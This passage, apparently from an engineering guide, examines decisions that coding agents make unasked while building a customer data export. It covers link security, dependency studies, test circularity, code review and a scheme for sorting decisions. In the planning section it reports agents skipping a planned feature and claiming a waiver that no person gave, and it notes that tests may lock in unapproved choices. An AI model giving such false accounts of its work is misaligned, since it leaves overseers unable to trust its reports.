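The export relies on the company's existing login, so it involves no new decision about password hashing, but it does involve all the others. The first concerns the emailed link, which `signed_link` created in the earlier code. It works for anyone who has it, so it is effectively a token that lasts seven days. A former partner who still shares the customer's mailbox could use it, and the company's logs may not distinguish between the two.

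A safer design puts an ordinary page address in the email and makes the application check each download:

```python
def download_export(export_id, user):
    require_sign_in(user)
    export = db.find(Export, id=export_id, customer_id=user.id)
    if export is None:
        return not_found()
    return redirect(storage.signed_link(export.path, expires_in=60))
```

The first line inside the function rejects visitors who have not signed in. The database query then prevents customers from accessing someone else's export. The application responds as if that export did not exist, so the customer cannot tell whether it exists. The code creates a signed link only after both checks pass, and the link works for one minute.

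The table compares answers that an agent could give unasked with answers that would suit the export.

| Decision | A possible unasked answer | A better answer for the export |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the emailed link | Anyone who has it | The signed-in customer who requested the export |
| How long a direct link to the file works | Seven days | One minute, created after the access check |
| How often a customer can request an export | No limit | One at a time, and a few a day |
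| Where the support provider's access key is kept | In the source code | In the company's store for secrets |

If downloading an export requires a sign-in, a customer who requests one and then closes the account can't collect it. The company could keep the account open until the download, or offer those customers a link that works without a login and expires within hours. Somebody should make this choice deliberately, because departing customers are among the most likely to want an export.

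### How often agents add dependencies

The specification also does not specify how to build the export archive, so the agent could install a library to do it. A new dependency adds code the team did not write, usually including other packages the library needs, and the team has to keep all of it up to date.

Two 2026 studies of agents' dependencies use the same public collection of pull requests but give different impressions of how well agents manage them. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) concludes that agents rarely add dependencies and handle versions well when they do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents' dependency changes make projects less secure overall. The second study is the groundwork for DepDec-Bench, a planned test of whether agents choose dependencies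 sensibly.

| | Twist and Zhang | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests | 26,760, in four languages | 33,596, across seven package ecosystems |
| What they counted | Pull requests that add a new dependency | Every dependency added, removed or updated |
| How many they found | 345 pull requests (1.3%), adding 2,128 dependencies | 53,277 changes |
| What they checked | Does the entry specify a version? | Did the chosen version have a known vulnerability at the time? |
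| Result | 75.0% of the 2,128 did | 2.5% of 37,574 additions and updates did |

Much of the contrast comes from the studies' different denominators. A pull request that fixes a typing error counts towards the 26,760 and lowers the 1.3%, but it doesn't affect the 2.5%, which covers only dependencies that an agent added or updated. The 75.0% is a share of dependencies rather than pull requests, so it depends heavily on a few pull requests that set up entire projects and added many packages at once.

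The studies also measure different things. Twist and Zhang count an entry such as `requests==2.31.0` as good practice because it specifies a version. Singla and colleagues checked whether anyone had already reported a vulnerability in the chosen version, so the same line can pass the first check and fail the second.

These differences don't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions, 45% of the agents' changes, which is more than eleven times the 2,128 that Twist and Zhang found. The four languages cover about 80% of the agents' pull requests, so the missing languages are unlikely to account for such a gap. One study may have counted too many additions, for instance by including packages that moved from one file to another, or the other may have counted too few. In TypeScript and JavaScript, Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in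 only nine of 7,480 pull requests, although 38% of those pull requests imported an outside library. They acknowledge that their method, which searches fragments of files for certain patterns, can miss cases, so the 1.3% is best read as a low estimate.

#### Known vulnerabilities

Singla and colleagues compared the agents with people who contributed pull requests to the same collection. The agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 924 cases, or 2.5% of their dependency additions and updates, against 1.6% for people. A safe version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases.

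The vulnerable versions that agents chose would often have been harder to replace with safe ones than those that people chose. Software versions commonly have three numbers, and a change in the first, such as from 1 to 2, is a major upgrade, which means existing code may stop working. Among the vulnerable versions that agents chose, 36.8% needed a major upgrade to reach a patched release, compared with 12.9% of those that people chose. A team that needs a major upgrade may have to rewrite working code before it can install a security fix.

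The agents' changes also introduced known vulnerabilities 924 times and fixed them 826 times, a net increase of 98. People's changes introduced them 659 times and fixed them 1,975 times, a net decrease of 1,316.

This does not show that a person would have chosen better on the same tasks. The collection does not match agents' tasks with people's, and the work seems to have differed. People's pull requests changed almost ten dependencies each on average, while agents' changed fewer than two, so people may have done more of the maintenance that removes old vulnerabilities. The firmer finding for an approver is that agents regularly chose vulnerable versions when safe ones existed, and that testing whether the feature works would not have revealed this.

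### Blocking old versions as the agent writes them

Agents often specify a dependency version they remember from training, which may be years out of date. The pull requests in the two studies come from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still do this. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested Claude Code (running Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) three times each on 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency. It counted a choice as stale if the agent's entry ruled out the latest release.

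| Where the dependency comes from | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well where a command could fetch the current version. The command `npm install react` installs the latest release of React without a version number. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory. For example, they requested version 4 of a very common step when version 7 was current.

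YUL, the tool that the researchers built, uses a hook, a program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. It steps in before the dependency reaches the project's files:

1. The agent tries to save a file that lists dependencies, or to run a command that installs a particular version.
2. The hook stops the action and extracts each package name and version.
3. It looks up each package in the public registry from which developers download it.
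4. If an entry rules out the latest release, or the package does not exist, the hook blocks the action and sends the agent a correction.
5. The agent tries again, and the hook checks the new attempt.

An instruction to use current versions works only if the agent follows it, whereas the hook runs every time. With YUL in place, the agents made stale choices at about the same rate but ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs (93%) with Opus and 52 of 54 (96%) with DeepSeek. In two of the five failures, DeepSeek rejected the correction as a possible trick because the suggested releases were newer than its training data. In two others, the agent had declared the dependency in an unusual part of a file that YUL did not read. In the fifth, the agent kept an older version for compatibility.

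Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. The check for missing packages guards against this. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, YUL blocked the attempt.

The latest release is not always the right one, though. One task targeted an old version of Java, and both agents sensibly chose an older release of the Kotlin language that still supported it. A new release can also be dangerous. Ong and Vikati describe how an attacker took over a maintainer's account on 31 March 2026 and published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library with about 83 million downloads a week. A security company noticed within six minutes, but a hook that requires the latest release could have directed an agent to the malicious version until the registry withdrew it.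 For this reason, some teams wait several days before adopting any update, although this also delays security fixes.

YUL also accepts any package that exists and is current. It can't determine whether the project needed the package, whether its licence suits the company, or whether anyone still maintains it.

### Building a component or choosing a product

An agent can also write a component itself instead of adding a new product. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts about 20 kinds of technology, such as databases, logins and email, using three models and four small starter projects. The prompts never named a product, and the researchers could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses.

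Custom code was the most common single answer, with 252 choices (12%), and appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. GitHub Actions was next, with 152. The comparison somewhat favors custom code, because it could appear in many categories and GitHub Actions in only one. An outside product or library led in most categories, but custom code led for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), with 69% of the choices, and for authentication, with 48%.

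Responses classed as custom can still have dependencies. Claude Code's answers for Python logins all counted as custom because they used no outside login service, but they relied on libraries to hash passwords and create tokens. Claude Code also categorized its own responses, and about a fifth of the 50 custom ones that the researchers reviewed were ambiguous.

#### Newer models and other agents

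Newer Claude models write more of these components themselves. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Fable 5 wrote custom code in 21.4% of its choices and Opus 4.8 in 20.5%, compared with 11% to 13.7% for the three earlier models given the same prompts. The change was largest for caching, where Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases.

Fable designed many of its custom components to be temporary. For about a third of them, it named a product that could replace them later, and for all 16 of its caches that product was Redis, a widely used data store. Fable sometimes had practical reasons for building its own component. It built one login that ran only in the browser because the service it would otherwise have used required an account and access keys that only a person could create. Such a login may be enough for a prototype, but it can't protect data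 on a server, because the user controls the browser. An approver who sees a working login page would have to read the agent's explanation to learn that it was a stand-in.

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) found that custom code was the most common choice of both agents for rate limiting, managing secrets, and authorization (the rules about who may do what). It made up 55% of Codex's authorization choices and 81% of Claude Code's. Writing authorization rules in-house is reasonable because they are often particular to a company, but it makes the access checks described above more important.

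#### How far these results carry over

Amplifying, which published all of these studies, sells benchmarking to companies that make developer tools. It writes its reports partly for vendors who want agents to choose their products, and it treats custom code as a lost or postponed sale. A team deciding what to build has no reason to see custom code that way. Writing for vendors influences which categories the studies cover and how the reports present the results, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

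The prompts are a bigger limitation for someone approving specifications. Many were direct requests to choose a technology, such as "i need a database, what should i use". A person who types that expects a recommendation and will probably read it. In the export, the agent would choose how to store files or run background jobs during another task. The studies show which answers agents tend to favour, but not how often they make such a choice unprompted or whether they mention it.

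The results still suggest checking where the export stores its files. In the February study, Claude Code stored files on the server's own disk in 65% of its answers for the Python project, but favoured a hosted storage service for the Next.js project. If the export uses the server's disk, replacing the server would break every emailed link. With two servers, a customer's request might go to the one that doesn't have the file.

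### Writing code or importing it

An imported library has usually had more users and more testing than code an agent has just written. When someone finds a vulnerability, its maintainers can publish a fix and automated tools can warn the teams that use it. But the team also has to trust those maintainers and the security of their accounts, as the axios attack showed.

Code written in-house avoids that exposure, but nobody outside the company will look for its faults. In the builds that Ong and Vikati examined, Claude Code always used a library to create login tokens, whereas Codex wrote its own code in two of its six builds. The Python version worked, but it had two weaknesses that a reviewer would have to know to look for. It compared signatures in a way that takes slightly longer when more of the signature is correct, which could in theory help an attacker guess it. It also failed to check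 the signing method specified in each token, a check that guards against tokens marked as needing no signature.

The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much code the team would have to maintain. A function that formats dates for one page is hardly worth a dependency. Cryptography and login tokens are worth one, unless the language already includes a well-tested version, because mistakes in them are hard to see and harm customers. Codex's password hashing was sound because it used functions built into the language instead of its own method.

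#### The archive library

The archive falls between these cases. Nobody should have an agent write the ZIP format from scratch, since customers need a file that opens on every computer and the format has many details to get wrong. But the agent may not need a new dependency either. Singla and colleagues plan to test whether agents reuse what a project already has and avoid packages they don't need, and the same order of preference works for the export:

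1. Use a suitable library that the project already includes.
2. Otherwise, use what comes with the language. Python, Go, Java and C# can all create ZIP files without a new package.
3. If neither is enough, add an established library at a current version, after checking its licence and who maintains it.

The third option is sometimes correct. Node.js, for example, has no built-in way to create a ZIP archive. Python has one, but it can't encrypt archives, so a company that wanted password-protected exports would need a library. The choice of library also depends on the size of the largest accounts, because some libraries assemble the entire archive in memory before saving it, which may work for 200 orders but crash the job at 40,000.

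A new dependency is at least visible, because the agent has to add a line to a file such as `package.json` or `requirements.txt`. In a pull request with hundreds of changed lines, it is worth finding that line first and asking what the package does that the project or the language could not already do.

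## Why unspecified decisions pass through review

It is harder to spot a decision about what the export does when the support provider is down than to spot a new library, because the decision may appear only as two lines in a function. Suppose the agent chose to return an empty list. A product manager approves the specification, a developer approves the plan, the tests pass and a second developer reviews the code. Then a customer opens the archive and finds no messages. The product manager and both developers can all do their jobs properly without learning about the empty list.

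In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog, Pandey describes a similar, hypothetical case. The build succeeds, the tests pass and the reviewer finds no major problem. After the merge, the team discovers that the agent misread an ambiguous requirement near the start. Researchers have tested most of these checks separately.

### Approving the specification and the plan

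The product manager approves the specification before the empty list exists. Nothing in the specification would prompt the manager to raise the question, because it refers to "account data" without mentioning that another company holds the support messages.

People have a better chance of noticing an unspecified decision when they review a plan. A developer who reads "fetch the messages from the support provider" may well ask what happens when the provider is down. But other questions arise only when two parts of a design interact. Suppose that, under the plan, the system retries a failed export for an hour and limits each customer to one export at a time. A customer whose export is stuck may click the button again during that hour, and the agent has to decide whether to refuse the request, restart the export or show a progress message.

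*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) tested a workflow with unusually careful planning. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, worked from documentation to rebuild ten Linux utilities, including the search tool grep, the text viewer less and the build tool make. The agents could not run the existing programs or read their code. Before writing any code, they turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, then wrote an architecture and a plan. The plan had to list every place where the manual was silent or ambiguous, and a person decided each one. Another agent criticised the documents until it had no more objections.

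Few companies plan a feature this thoroughly, and the planning settled many gaps. But the researchers report that many important ambiguities became apparent only during implementation, when features interacted or the agent had to make a concrete design choice. They don't give a count, so an approver can't learn from the study what share of decisions a good plan would catch. When the documents and tests gave no answer, a person could also run the original utility to see what it did. Most teams lack that option, and no team has it for a new data export.

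The agents didn't always follow the plans either. The plan for `less` correctly called for incremental scrolling, which several options needed, but the agents never built it, so the program accepted those options but they had no effect. In other cases, an agent skipped a feature and claimed that somebody had waived it, although the plan contained no waiver and the person in charge had not approved one. These are violations of the plan rather than unspecified decisions, but they show that a person can settle a decision in the plan and still not get it in the code. If the export plan requires warning customers about missing messages, the agent might write a `messages_missing` setting that no other code reads.

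### Tests written from the specification

An automated test runs the program on some input and compares the result with an expected one. It can reveal a decision only if the acceptable versions of the program behave differently on that input.

| Input | One acceptable version | Another acceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| A sphere of radius 3.5 | Volume of 179.59 | Volume of 179.59 |
| A sphere of radius −2 | An error | Volume of −33.51 |
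| An export while the support provider is working | A complete archive | A complete archive |
| An export while the support provider is down | An archive with an empty messages file | No archive, and an email explaining why |

The versions behave differently only for the negative radius and the outage. The sphere example comes from *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), which measured how often generated tests include an input that exposes such a difference. The benchmark has 40 short programming tasks. Each has a requirement that leaves one decision open and two reference programs built to differ only in that decision. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task from the requirement, for a total of 600 sets. Mitsui then checked whether any test in a set passed on one reference program and failed on the other.

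In 42.7% of the test sets, every test would pass whichever way the agent had decided. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5%, depending on the model.

The other 57.3% don't necessarily bring the decision to anyone's attention. A test that separates the two programs has to expect one of the two results, and the model chooses which. If the code produces that result, the test passes, and a person learns about the decision only by reading the test.

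Unspecified decisions pass through review partly because models tend to propose typical test inputs, even for a question they have just identified. One of Mitsui's tasks asks for the smallest number in a list, without specifying whether the program may reorder the list. A model asked for an input that would expose the difference may propose the list 3, 1, 2. The program returns 1 whether or not it reorders the list, so a test would also have to check the list afterwards. Mitsui's remedy is the decision pin, which stores an input for which two candidate programs give different results, along with the result a person chose.

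A model drafted the decision points, so the benchmark contains only gaps that a model could identify. The figures also come from small functions, and the percentage may be quite different for a whole feature. The inputs that would expose the export's decisions are certainly harder to set up than a negative number. A tester would need to simulate an outage, create an account with 40,000 orders or move a clock forward by a week.

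Tests can be weak even where the specification is clear. In the version of `less` that Shafique and colleagues generated, eleven options did nothing. They went undetected through four rounds of automated audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' version of `make` passed all of their tests and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing parts by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and the repairs took about another week.

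The file-transfer program tnftp is a better example of an unspecified decision. Its manual doesn't mention character encoding. The established version adopts the computer's language settings and accepts accented letters, whereas the agents' version keeps the basic settings and silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt. An audit against the manual had no rule for judging this difference. The researchers' final test was fuzzing, which runs a program on random input to find crashes and hangs. It favoured the agents' choice because the established version crashed in code that runs only with the fuller language settings.

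By that measure the agents' programs were good. They had five distinct failures across the ten utilities, fewer than the 19 in the established versions. But someone who needs to type a file name with an accent would still prefer the established version of tnftp.

### Tests written from the finished code

An agent that has already written the export can easily produce a test for the outage:

```python
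def test_support_provider_failure():
    support_api.fetch = always_fails
    assert get_support_messages(customer_id=8841) == []
```

The second line replaces the real request with one that always fails, and the third expects an empty list. The agent took that expectation from its own code, so the test passes. This looks careful to a reviewer because many test suites never cover failures, but the test only confirms that the code does what the agent wrote it to do. If the agent had chosen to stop the export instead, it would have written a test that expected an error, which would also have passed.

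Many test-generating tools create this circularity by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, point out that a test chosen this way can't reveal a fault in that code. It either misses the fault or expects the faulty result.

One study measured how often tests that a model writes from faulty code confirm the fault instead of revealing it. It introduced small artificial faults into 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three open-source Python projects, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and the usual tools would have discarded these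 because they failed on the code the model was given. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still passed only on the faulty code.

Unlike a fault, an unspecified decision such as the empty list has no correct version until somebody chooses one. The test still requires the agent's answer. If the team later decides that an outage should stop the export and a developer changes the function, the old test fails. The developer then has to work out whether the change broke something or the test recorded a choice that nobody made deliberately. An agent instructed to keep all tests passing might restore the empty list.

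Seeing the code also affects which tests a model writes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 methods from real Java projects, once from the buggy code and once from the repaired code. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents matched, even if the program stored them as different types. The buggy version treated them as different, and so did the test a model wrote from it. Across the benchmark, buggy code led to more tests that asserted the wrong behaviour and fewer that caught the bug.

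The results improved when Zhao and colleagues replaced the code in the prompt with a description of the method's purpose. Adding the description but keeping the code helped little. Similarly, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) found that expected results written from requirements alone matched the requirements better than they matched the program.

Hiding the code is therefore a good way to catch violations, but it helps much less with unspecified decisions because the description doesn't cover them either. All 600 of Mitsui's test sets came from the requirement.

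A test can create a requirement by accident. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a sorting test that requires records with equal keys to appear in a particular order, although nobody asked for one. If a test of the export fixed the order of two purchases made on the same day, it would fail after a harmless code change that swapped them.

### Code review

The reviewer sees the agent's choice in the diff but not the alternatives. According to Pandey, a final reviewer would have to reconstruct which assumptions the agent made, whether it looked for existing components, and whether the tests check the intended behaviour or only what the agent built. For the export, the reviewer would have to notice `return []`, recognise it as a choice about how to handle outages, and think of what else the code could have done.

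Reviewers also don't read everything. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. When the agent changed code, the developers read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. They usually watched the agent while it worked, and for 23% of all prompts this was their only check.

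An agent would normally disclose a decision in its explanation, so the low figure for explanations matters. Even if the agent's summary mentioned that the export omits support messages during an outage, the developer would read it less than a third of the time at the rate in this study. The three participants who had used Cursor before read even fewer explanations (18%). Several participants complained that the agent wrote too much, and one missed a link they were looking for because it was inside a long response.

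The study was small, all the participants worked for one company, and most were new to this kind of tool. They also knew the researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study measured whether they read the code, not whether they noticed the decisions in it. Watching an agent live is probably a weaker check now that agents take on longer jobs. In the study of Linux utilities, for example, `less` and `make` each took hundreds of commits (saved sets of changes).

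#### Asking a model to review

Mitsui tested whether a team could use a model, which can read every line of every change, to find what people skip. The model reviewed ten of the 40 tasks three times each. Mitsui gave it the specification, the tests and the code, and asked where the code might depart from what the author intended. It named the open decision in only 4 of the 30 reviews.

When Mitsui asked the model to review the requirement instead, it named the decision in all 30 cases. This is probably because the requirement alone leaves the question open, whereas the code and tests contain a plausible answer to every question, which makes it easy to overlook that there was anything to decide.

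But these reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the decision Mitsui was tracking. Some of the others may have been real gaps that the experiment didn't track. Even so, seven points is a lot for a function of a few lines, and the same kind of review of the export could easily produce dozens. An approver who received that list would see the outage and the name of the archive file together, with no indication of which one could hurt a customer.

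#### Running the agent again

A reviewer could also ask the agent to build the feature several times and look for differences, but this works only if the agent's choices vary between runs. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that models often settle on one reading of an incomplete request and repeat it.

One task in the MBPP exercises is to return the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. Across the MBPP exercises, models settled on a single wrong reading in about a tenth of the tasks. On versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the rate could rise to more than half.

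Comparing programs from different models should reveal more than comparing programs from the same model. Mitsui cites a separate benchmark of ambiguous tasks, Orchid, in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs and two from different models on 57%. But different models can also make the same choice. Ong and Vikati tested two agents, and neither limited failed logins in any of its builds, so a reviewer comparing their builds would have seen no difference on this point.

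### Architecture that nobody reviews as architecture

The empty list fits on one screen, but some decisions spread across the whole program, such as its framework, its database and the way it divides work between modules. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody reviews these choices as architecture when an agent makes them. It surveys six tools and identifies five mechanisms that produce these choices.

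| Mechanism | How it shapes the program | What it could settle in the export |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Different models write differently structured code | Whether the job uses a queue or a simple loop |
| Task decomposition | The way an agent splits work among subagents sets the boundaries between modules | Which module, if any, handles a half-finished export |
| Default configuration | Without rules from the team, the agent falls back on patterns from its training | Where the archive is stored |
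| Scaffolding and autonomous generation | A template or a single prompt brings a framework, database and login system with it | Which background-job system is available |
| Integration protocols | The tool determines how the program connects to outside services | How the code reaches the support provider |

The list is useful because it includes several choices made before the agent starts writing the feature. A developer who picks another model from a menu may not think of that as a design decision, and the choice will not appear in the diff. The survey shows that these mechanisms exist, but not how often each one leads to a choice the team would have rejected.

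Konrad and colleagues illustrate the argument with a customer-service chatbot. They had Claude Code build it three times from three different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for | Main parts of the result | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of common questions | A loader for the list and a chat handler | 141 | 2 |
| Return structured data with set fields, and validate it | A validator, retries and a fallback | 472 | 4 |
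| Use three tools: search a knowledge base, look up an account, pass the customer to a person | A tool registry, a loop that runs the tools and an SQLite database | 827 | 6 |

Konrad and colleagues describe these as the same task and conclude that prompt wording alone produced different systems. The demonstration doesn't support that conclusion, because the prompts required different capabilities. A chatbot that can look up accounts needs more code than one that reads from a fixed list, however someone words the request. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the difference. They do call the exercise an illustration rather than proof, and they acknowledge that the prompts themselves carried architectural expectations.

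To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to request the same behaviour in several phrasings, run each phrasing many times, and check whether the programs differ more between phrasings than between runs of the same phrasing.

The demonstration is more convincing as a source of unspecified decisions. According to the paper's summary of the prompts, the second asked for validation but not for retries or a fallback, and the third asked for three tools but not for a database. Those additions may be reasonable, but the fallback determines what a customer sees when the model's answer is unusable, and the database means that the company now stores something about its conversations. Someone who approved "use these three tools" would have had no reason to ask how long the company keeps that data.

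### Haven't programmers always filled the gaps?

Human developers also make decisions where the specification is silent. Richter and Papadakis note that developers often receive incomplete descriptions and have to ask questions, explore alternatives or commit to one reading. In Linux utilities, Shafique and colleagues found manuals that contradicted themselves, established programs that behaved differently from their manuals, and test suites that required behaviour no manual mentioned. People had made those decisions over the years without updating the documentation to match.

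Konrad and colleagues reply that agents differ from human programmers in scale, speed and opacity. They do not measure any of these differences in their paper, and the other studies discussed here provide only partial evidence on them.

The claim about scale is that an agent can choose the framework, database, login system and deployment in a single interaction, so the choices arrive together instead of as separate proposals. This describes such tools fairly, but the sources here include no count of the unspecified decisions in a person's code and an agent's code for the same feature. Wu's average of 3.8 assumptions per program covers only generated code, and a person writing the same short functions would have had to make many of the same choices.

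Speed refers to agents making in seconds decisions that a team might discuss for days. The paper reports no timings for either. Agents are plainly fast at some jobs. One took about 15 minutes to replace the pattern-matching library in the generated version of ptx, a program that makes indexes, though the researchers didn't time a person on the same job. Programmers also make many small choices in seconds while typing. An approver would care whether code arrives faster than people can review it. That seems likely for many teams, but these studies didn't measure it.

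Opacity, by which Konrad and colleagues mean that the choices sit in generated code with no recorded reason, has the most evidence behind it. Mitsui found that a decision can be hard to find from the tests and the code, and Kumar and colleagues found that developers often skip the explanation. Neither study included human-written code for comparison, so a reviewer might miss the empty list just as easily in a colleague's code. Agents also aren't always opaque. During the ptx replacement, the agent noticed that the new library couldn't support the pattern syntax that two options needed, and asked a person what to do.

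A more practical difference is what happens when someone later asks about a choice. A colleague who wrote the empty list may remember why, or admit to not having thought about it. One developer in the study by Kumar and colleagues lost confidence in the agent because it would reverse a change as soon as the developer said it was wrong. The agent in that study ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the invented waivers came from a much newer model. An agent's account of why it left the messages out of the export may therefore be an explanation it produced on request, and the product manager would need a record written at the time to check it against.

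## Sorting the decisions that need a person from those that do not

Mitsui's model reviews typically listed seven points for a function of a few lines, so a list of every choice in the export would be too long for the product manager to check. The team therefore has to sort the agent's decisions by how much human attention each one deserves, and four outcomes are enough for most projects.

| Outcome | What happens | Example from the export |
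|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The agent does nothing that depends on the answer until a person gives one | Who can open the download link |
| Decide and flag for approval | The agent chooses and carries on, but a person has to accept the choice before release | Whether to cancel the export or send part of it when the support provider is down |
| Decide and log | The agent adds its choice to a list that people can consult, and nobody has to approve it | Building the archive with a library the project already uses |
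| Decide without a record | The agent chooses and moves on | What to call the archive file |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate that forbids some agent actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person, depending on how reversible and damaging they are. If the classes of action are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, somebody has to keep maintaining them.

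An agent, or a person reading its plan, can sort a decision by answering these questions in order:

1. Could a wrong answer harm someone outside the team? If so, ask first, unless a person has already accepted a rule that covers the case.
2. Does a project convention already answer the question? If so, follow it and log the choice.
3. Would changing the answer later probably cost more than asking now? If so, ask first, or flag the decision if it will stay cheap to change until release.
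4. Would anyone notice if the answer were wrong? If not, flag it. If so, log it when a later developer might want the reason, and otherwise keep no record.

The question about harm comes first because a project's conventions can themselves be harmful. If the rest of the project writes whole customer records to its logs, an agent that follows that convention will log whole support messages too. The question about noticing covers decisions like leaving out an index, which slows every export a little without causing an error. A badly named file, by contrast, will be visible to the first customer who downloads it.

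### Two older ways to sort decisions

Software teams have long sorted decisions by whether to write them down. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard proposed recording "architecturally significant" decisions, meaning those that affect a system's structure, non-functional characteristics (such as speed), dependencies, interfaces or construction techniques. Without such records, a newcomer has to either accept or change old decisions blindly. arc42, a template for documenting architecture, adds decisions that are risky or have expensive or long-lasting effects, but advises against documenting every tiny one. Red Hat also reserves the records for larger decisions.

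Suppose that the agent, while debugging the export, adds this line:

```python
log.info(f"exporting {customer}, messages: {messages}")
```

The debugging line copies the customer's support messages into the company's logs. It adds no dependency or interface and doesn't change the system's structure. Privacy could count as a non-functional characteristic, but few developers would think of a tiny debugging line as architecture. Nygard's criterion does cover a small date-formatting library, because that is a dependency. The criterion works well for Nygard's purpose, which was to explain a system's design to future developers, but it is a poor guide to what could hurt a customer.

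The other common test is whether a decision can be reversed, which comes from Jeff Bezos's letters to Amazon's shareholders. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) quotes his definition of Type 1 decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible — one-way doors". Type 2 decisions are reversible. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos* quotes his complaint that large organisations become slow and risk-averse because they use the heavy Type 1 process for both types. The following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, recommends a lightweight process for reversible decisions and adds, "so what if you're wrong?" Gupta (2017) repeated this as career advice under the heading "Any decision can be undone", which omits Type 1 decisions.

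A developer can delete the log line in a minute, but the messages it has already written stay in the logs, and perhaps in backups or with an outside company that stores the logs. The two-way door test works better if the team considers what would remain after somebody changed the code back. With the filename, a few customers would have oddly named files, while with the log line, anyone with access to the logs could still read the messages of every customer who had requested an export.

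Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, avoids this mistake by classifying what an agent's action does separately from how sensitive the data is. Yan separates the two because an agent that reads a bank record changes no data but still exposes someone's finances.

### The cost of asking

When a wrong answer would cost only the team's time, the choice between asking and deciding is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the person would not want the agent's default, *C* the time it would take to change that default later, and *t* the time that a question takes from the person. Asking is worthwhile when

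*p* × *C* > *t*

This is a simple case of the rule in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The agent estimates how good the outcome will be if it acts now, and how good it will be on average across the answers the person might give if it asks first. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the burden of the question. If the default is wrong with probability *p*, only a wrong default causes a loss, of size *C*, and the person's answer always settles the matter, then asking avoids an average loss of *p* × *C*, which is what the question is worth.

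Practitioners reach a similar rule without a formal derivation. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports that 22 participants at a software conference in July 2026 discussed how closely people should supervise agents and agreed on criticality as the measure. One participant described criticality as the combination of uncertainty and cost of change.

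All the numbers below are invented. A question takes ten minutes, which covers reading it, thinking about it and getting back to other work. (Researchers have measured that recovery time, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).)

| Decision | The agent's default | Chance that it is unwanted | Cost of changing it after release | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link access | Anyone who has the link | 40% | 480 minutes | 192 minutes |
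| Provider outage | Send a partial archive with a note | 40% | 300 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Filename | `export-8841.zip` | 30% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Link access easily clears the ten-minute bar, but the filename wouldn't even if the agent were certain that the product manager would dislike it, because changing the name takes less time than discussing it.

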